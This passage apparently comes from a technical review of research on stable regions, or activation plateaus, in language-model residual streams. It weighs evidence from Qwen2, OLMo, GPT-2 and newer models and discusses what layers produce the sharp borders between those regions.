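The models were Qwen2 with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and OLMo with 1 and 7 billion. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" in place of "very". For this pair in Qwen2-0.5B, the output stayed close to its starting point, jumped, and then stayed close to its end point. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was nearly straight. Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts occupy different stable regions and similar prompts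 share one.

The three similar and three dissimilar pairs were chosen by hand, and some of the labels are debatable. A pair ending in "call her" and "call him" counted as dissimilar, while one ending in "pages of" and "pages in" counted as similar. The difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was also smaller in the larger Qwen2 models.

A larger test used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The typical curve was sharper in larger models of both families. A straight line would have a slope of 1 throughout, but some pairs in Qwen2-0.5B had a maximum slope above 10, so about a fifth of the total change happened in a single step.

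In that model, pairs with a maximum slope below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, and pairs above 10 ended in different tokens. Janiak and colleagues take this as evidence that the regions correspond to meaning. But the low-slope pairs include "And when the" and "how much I am in the", which have little in common except their last word. After only one layer, the vector probably still depends mostly on the last token, so A and B would be close together, and any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance.

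The sharp jumps develop during training. In untrained OLMo models, the curves were nearly straight, and they became sharper as the models processed more text. The sharpening levelled off earlier in the smaller model. Janiak and colleagues also mapped flat slices through three real vectors, colouring each point by how closely its output resembled each of theirs. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. Later they formed solid patches with narrow borders, and some patches seemed to split as training went on.

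### Constant output and constant linear maps

In a linear region, the Jacobian is constant, so the output changes at a steady rate along a straight path. In a stable region, the output barely changes, so the Jacobian has little effect along the path but can vary.

The function σ(20(x − 0.5)) shows the difference between a plateau and a linear region. It is nearly 0 at x = 0, rises steeply around x = 0.5, and is nearly 1 at x = 1. Between x = 0.1 and x = 0.2, the output rises by only 0.002, but the slope grows about sevenfold. The function has two plateaus but no linear region. The function f(x) = x is linear everywhere and has no plateau.

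A linear region would therefore produce the nearly straight curves seen for similar prompts. The prompts also share a stable region only if the total change d(1) is small, and dividing by d(1) hides its size.

The size of a stable region also depends on how much the output is allowed to change within it. *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks*, a thesis proposal (Nonaka, 2026), defines the plateau around an input as the connected set of inputs whose outputs stay within a distance r of that input's output. In the example, the plateau around x = 0 ends at x = 0.27 if r is 0.01 and at x = 0.39 if r is 0.1. Under this definition, the plateaus of nearby inputs can overlap, unlike the polytopes of a ReLU network, which meet only at their borders.

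### Counting gate flips

Janiak and colleagues argue that stable regions are much larger than polytopes. In Qwen2-0.5B, they compared the signs of the last layer's 4,864 gates at the two ends of each path. Hundreds or thousands of gates had changed sign, but the output usually jumped only once.

They call this a weak lower bound on the number of polytope boundaries crossed. A gate that switches on and then off again has the same sign at both ends, so it adds nothing to the count. They also did not count the roughly 107,000 gates in the 22 other layers that the altered vector passes through.

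More seriously, the count does not show where on the path the gates flipped. The two ends lie on opposite sides of the jump, so most of the flips could have happened during the jump, with few inside either stable region. This is plausible for the last layer, because its input may itself have jumped. The number of flips is also unremarkable, since with random gate weights, two vectors 60° apart would differ in about 1,620 of the 4,864 signs.

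In *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) counted sign changes at every step of a path in GPT-2 Large and divided each count by the distance the MLP's input moved. The rate rose only moderately at the jump, which suggests that neurons also change sign on the plateaus. This is better evidence than the comparison of end points that stable regions contain many sign cells.

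These cells are still not linear regions. Qwen2 has SwiGLU MLPs, and the slope of a SiLU gate only goes from 0.45 to 0.55 as its pre-activation rises from −0.1 to 0.1. Even with ReLU gates, the MLPs would be quadratic between sign changes.

### What could produce the jumps

An untrained model has the same kinds of attention, normalization and activation function as a trained one, but its curves are nearly straight, so the jumps must depend on the learned weights.

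Normalization could sharpen the curves slightly because the paths are straight lines. A straight line between two vectors of equal length is closest to the origin at its midpoint, so the vector's direction turns fastest there. Janiak and colleagues write that most of their paths stay close to the sphere on which real activations lie. But if A and B are at right angles, the midpoint is 29% shorter than either, and the direction turns twice as fast there as at the ends. For a single normalization step, this gives a maximum slope of about 1.3, which is far too small to explain a slope of 10. Heimersheim and Mendel also found plateaus when they held the length fixed.

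Shinkle and Heimersheim tested the three suspects in GPT-2 Large, using curved paths that avoid the shortening:

| Change to the model | Effect on the plateaus |
|---|---|
| Attention outputs fixed at their average over the path | Small |
| MLP outputs fixed at their average over the path | Plateaus disappear |
| LayerNorm removed by fine-tuning | Almost none |

The MLPs are therefore necessary for the plateaus in this model. The evidence on LayerNorm is weaker, because the third test used Baroni and colleagues' fine-tuned version, in which the MLPs may have taken over part of LayerNorm's role. In the original model, the stream vector becomes shorter near the jump, which makes LayerNorm more sensitive there. Attention seems to contribute little in the cases tested, although it could in principle create plateaus, since softmax can move a token's weight from almost 0 to almost 1 as its score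 overtakes the others.

Shinkle and Heimersheim changed the residual stream at one point and measured it at a later one. With each layer in between, the plateaus became flatter and the border sharper, so no single layer produced the jump. The norms of the MLPs' Jacobians also peaked at the border.

Smooth neurons can together create sharp borders even if none of them has a sharp threshold. Repeatedly applying the smooth function 3x² − 2x³ shows how. It leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged and moves every other number between 0 and 1 towards the nearer end. Applying it once moves 0.4 to 0.352 and 0.6 to 0.648. After five applications they are at 0.028 and 0.972, so the middle fifth of the input range accounts for 94% of the change in output.

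*Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that training a network to classify inputs stretches the space around the borders between classes. Predicting the next token is also a classification task, so language models may learn something similar.

Later layers might also cancel changes made in earlier ones. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), the effect of a vector injected into the residual stream faded over the following layers. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's changes even without an injected vector, in five of seven model families (all but GPT-2 and Phi). GPT-2 has plateaus without this cancellation, so it can't be their general cause, though it may strengthen them in other models.

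### Gemma and newer models

Janiak and colleagues note that they tested only a few fairly small models. They mention similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama, but not for Gemma, and give no data for Gemma.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, and in Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Aya and Yi models. Their result casts doubt on the exception but doesn't fully settle it, because they rotated the residual stream in chosen directions instead of moving it in a straight line from one prompt's vector to another's.

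Their main question was whether the plateaus have a special shape. If models correct errors, a push along a real feature should change the output sooner than an equally large push along a mixture of features. They estimated feature directions from pairs of sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and modelled the response to a push as a function of

w₁|a₁|ᵖ + w₂|a₂|ᵖ

Here a₁ and a₂ are the push's components along two directions, and w₁ and w₂ are the model's sensitivities to them. If p is 2 and the sensitivities are equal, a mixture leaves the plateau at the same push size as a single direction. With a larger p, the mixture needs a bigger push. The median p was 2.30 for the estimated features and 2.02 for random directions. At 2.30, an equal mixture needs a push only about 5% larger, so the effect is consistent but small. Imperfect estimates of the features could have weakened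 it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that the plateaus might reflect some other kind of learned robustness.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) extended the work to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They moved the residual stream along circles through two activations and measured how fast the output of a block of layers changed. The speed typically peaked between two real activations, but generally not between artificial activations with the same mean and covariance. The height of the peak distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUC of 94% to 98%. For a single layer, the speed curves of real and artificial pairs did not differ significantly, which again suggests that the borders build up over several layers.

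The borders also have some practical use. Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese by adding a vector to the stream. On web text, the best fixed strength left 8.2% of next tokens in a non-Chinese script. Choosing the strength separately for each token, so that the stream landed where the output changed most slowly, reduced this to 6.6%. The best possible strength for each token would have given 3.9%.

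A model's output can pass through intermediate answers as its input changes gradually. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 8B how many fruits were mentioned in a sentence that repeated the word "apple" four times. They then gradually reduced those tokens' attention weight, as if each were only a fraction of a word. The answers 4, 3, 2 and 1 became most likely in turn, with smooth transitions between them. This experiment changed how much the tokens counted without changing their vectors, so it does not contradict the curves from Qwen2 and OLMo. But it shows that a model can give meaningful intermediate answers to inputs that fall between those it saw in training.
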